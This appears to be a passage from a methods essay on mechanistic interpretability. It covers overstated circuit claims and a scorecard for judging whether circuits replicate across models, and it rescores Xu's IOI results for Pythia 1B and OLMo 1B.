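A careful experiment can still lead to an overstated conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide claims into three levels. Associational claims describe what occurs together, interventional claims describe the average effect of a change, and counterfactual claims describe what would have happened on a particular prompt. The paper also classes claims that a component is necessary or unique as counterfactual. For example, patching can show that a set of heads is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model has no other route to it. Readers may take "the IOI circuit" to mean that there is no other route.

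Joshi and colleagues rated 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher level of claim than the method supports. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The overall figure is rough because Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings, and seven language models that repeated them with a fixed prompt produced rates from 34% to 66%. The figure also doesn't measure whether the findings are correct.

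Words like "encodes" are hard to classify. The paper classifies "encodes" as associational in its checklist but as counterfactual in its rating guide. Describing the experiment avoids this problem. Ablation can support the claim that "removing these five heads lowers IOI accuracy in both models", but the claim that "both models use the same circuit" needs evidence about how the heads are connected and what they pass on.

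### A scorecard for each strength of claim

Averaging the evidence into one score would hide these differences. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects single scores because a circuit with strong evidence in one model could receive the same number as a circuit with moderate evidence in two. The scorecard below therefore gives a separate verdict for each of the five strengths of claim.

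| Claim | Replicated | Partly replicated | Not replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The target prefers the right name on nearly all the shared prompts | It does so only for some wordings or name orders | It shows no reliable preference on prompts that the source gets right |
| Algorithm | Swapping the variable has the predicted effect, and prompts that separate rival algorithms give the same answers as in the source | Only one of these tests succeeds | The target gives a rival algorithm's answers |
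| Head roles | Heads have the right attention and output, and removing them does clearly more damage than removing matched random heads | Some roles pass, or a role passes only some of the tests | Heads with the right attention have no effect, even after the researcher removes possible backups |
| Connections | Path patching finds the same senders changing the same inputs of the same receivers | The main connections match, or a sender changes a different input | The receivers respond to other senders and not to the expected ones |
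| Features | A matched feature has the same causes and the same effects | Only its causes or only its effects match | Reversing it changes the source's answer but not the target's |

The fourth verdict, "not tested," applies if the researcher didn't run the experiment, ran it without a usable control, or used a test that the source model also fails, such as checking whether performance collapses without the name movers.

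The researcher should decide in advance what numbers count as "nearly all" or "clearly more", using repeated runs on the source model as a guide. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud also recommends registering the prediction before generating the test data, then testing it blind on models that were not used to form it.

### "No circuit found" and "a different circuit found"

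A search that finds nothing supports only the first of these conclusions. The Llama result on number comparison is an example, because Bhardia and colleagues stopped before trying path patching there. To conclude that the target uses a different circuit, a researcher needs positive evidence:

- The same code recovers a known circuit in another model.
- The target has a circuit of its own that passes the tests the source's circuit passed.
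- The source's mechanism has little effect in the target, even after the researcher removes its candidate heads and their backups together.
- The target's mechanism has little effect in the source. Without this check, both models may contain both mechanisms, with each search having found only one.
- The difference is larger than the difference between repeated searches in one model and, if other seeds exist, between seeds.

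The comparison of Mamba with a transformer on repeated sequences comes closer to meeting these conditions, because path patching located a step that the two models carry out differently.

A researcher with only some of this evidence can still report that the models depend on different components. This is a narrower claim than saying they use different circuits, because two models can divide the same circuit's work differently among its parts.

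### Rescoring Xu's IOI results

Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B shows how much the verdict on replication depends on the claim being tested. In the table, Pythia is the source model and OLMo is the target. Changes in accuracy are given in percentage points, with the average for ten random groups in brackets.

| Claim | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the right name | 99.8% of prompts | 100% of prompts | Replicated |
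| IOI depends on heads that look from "to" to the subject | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | Replicated |
| IOI depends most on previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | Not replicated |
| Those subject-attending heads steer the name movers | No path patching | No path patching | Not tested |
| The model discards the repeated name | No test of the algorithm | No test of the algorithm | Not tested |

Xu emphasises the third row and concludes that the models solve IOI in different ways. On this view, asking for "the circuit" behind an ability is a badly formed question. Xu compares it to asking for "the protein for vision", when vertebrates, octopuses and insects see using different proteins. Researchers should therefore search each new model from scratch, on this view.

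There is a good case for this reading, because a huge loss in one model and a small gain in the other is a difference in kind. OLMo seems to rely on its previous-token heads for IOI much less than Pythia does, if at all. Anyone who used Pythia's results to choose which heads to monitor or edit in OLMo would choose the wrong ones.

But a group's rank depends on the other groups' effects as well as its own. Removing the S-inhibition candidates lowers performance by almost the same amount in both models. They rank second in Pythia only because the previous-token heads matter even more there, and first in OLMo because no other group matters more. Xu therefore labels them a secondary cause in Pythia and the primary cause in OLMo. A prediction that these heads would matter in OLMo, without specifying their rank, would have been correct.

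The ranking also lacks a baseline in the original model. Xu describes the name movers as the primary group in GPT-2 small, but removing them has so little effect there that they might not rank first under Xu's own test. Xu's labels also overstate the difference between the name-mover results in Pythia and OLMo. Xu calls the candidates a correlate in Pythia and a partial secondary cause in OLMo, but in both models the effect of removing them was only about one standard deviation from the random average.

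The agreement on S-inhibition heads is also limited. The losses were 3.9 standard deviations from the random average in Pythia and 2.7 in OLMo, but neither result can reach 5% significance with ten random groups. Xu's attention score covers more than the original role, and nobody has tested what the candidate heads write. Under the scorecard, the full S-inhibition role is only partly replicated, although the narrower claim in the table passes.

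The models may also differ in what these heads do. Xu describes the OLMo heads as writing a signal that lowers the subject's logit, not as steering the name movers. If path patching confirmed this in OLMo but showed that the Pythia heads steer the name movers, the second row of the table would still hold, but the claim about connections would be false.

In OLMoE, the dependence on the S-inhibition candidates did not replicate when measured by accuracy. The fall in logit difference suggests that it did, but replication by that measure counts as not tested until someone also records the logit difference for the random groups.
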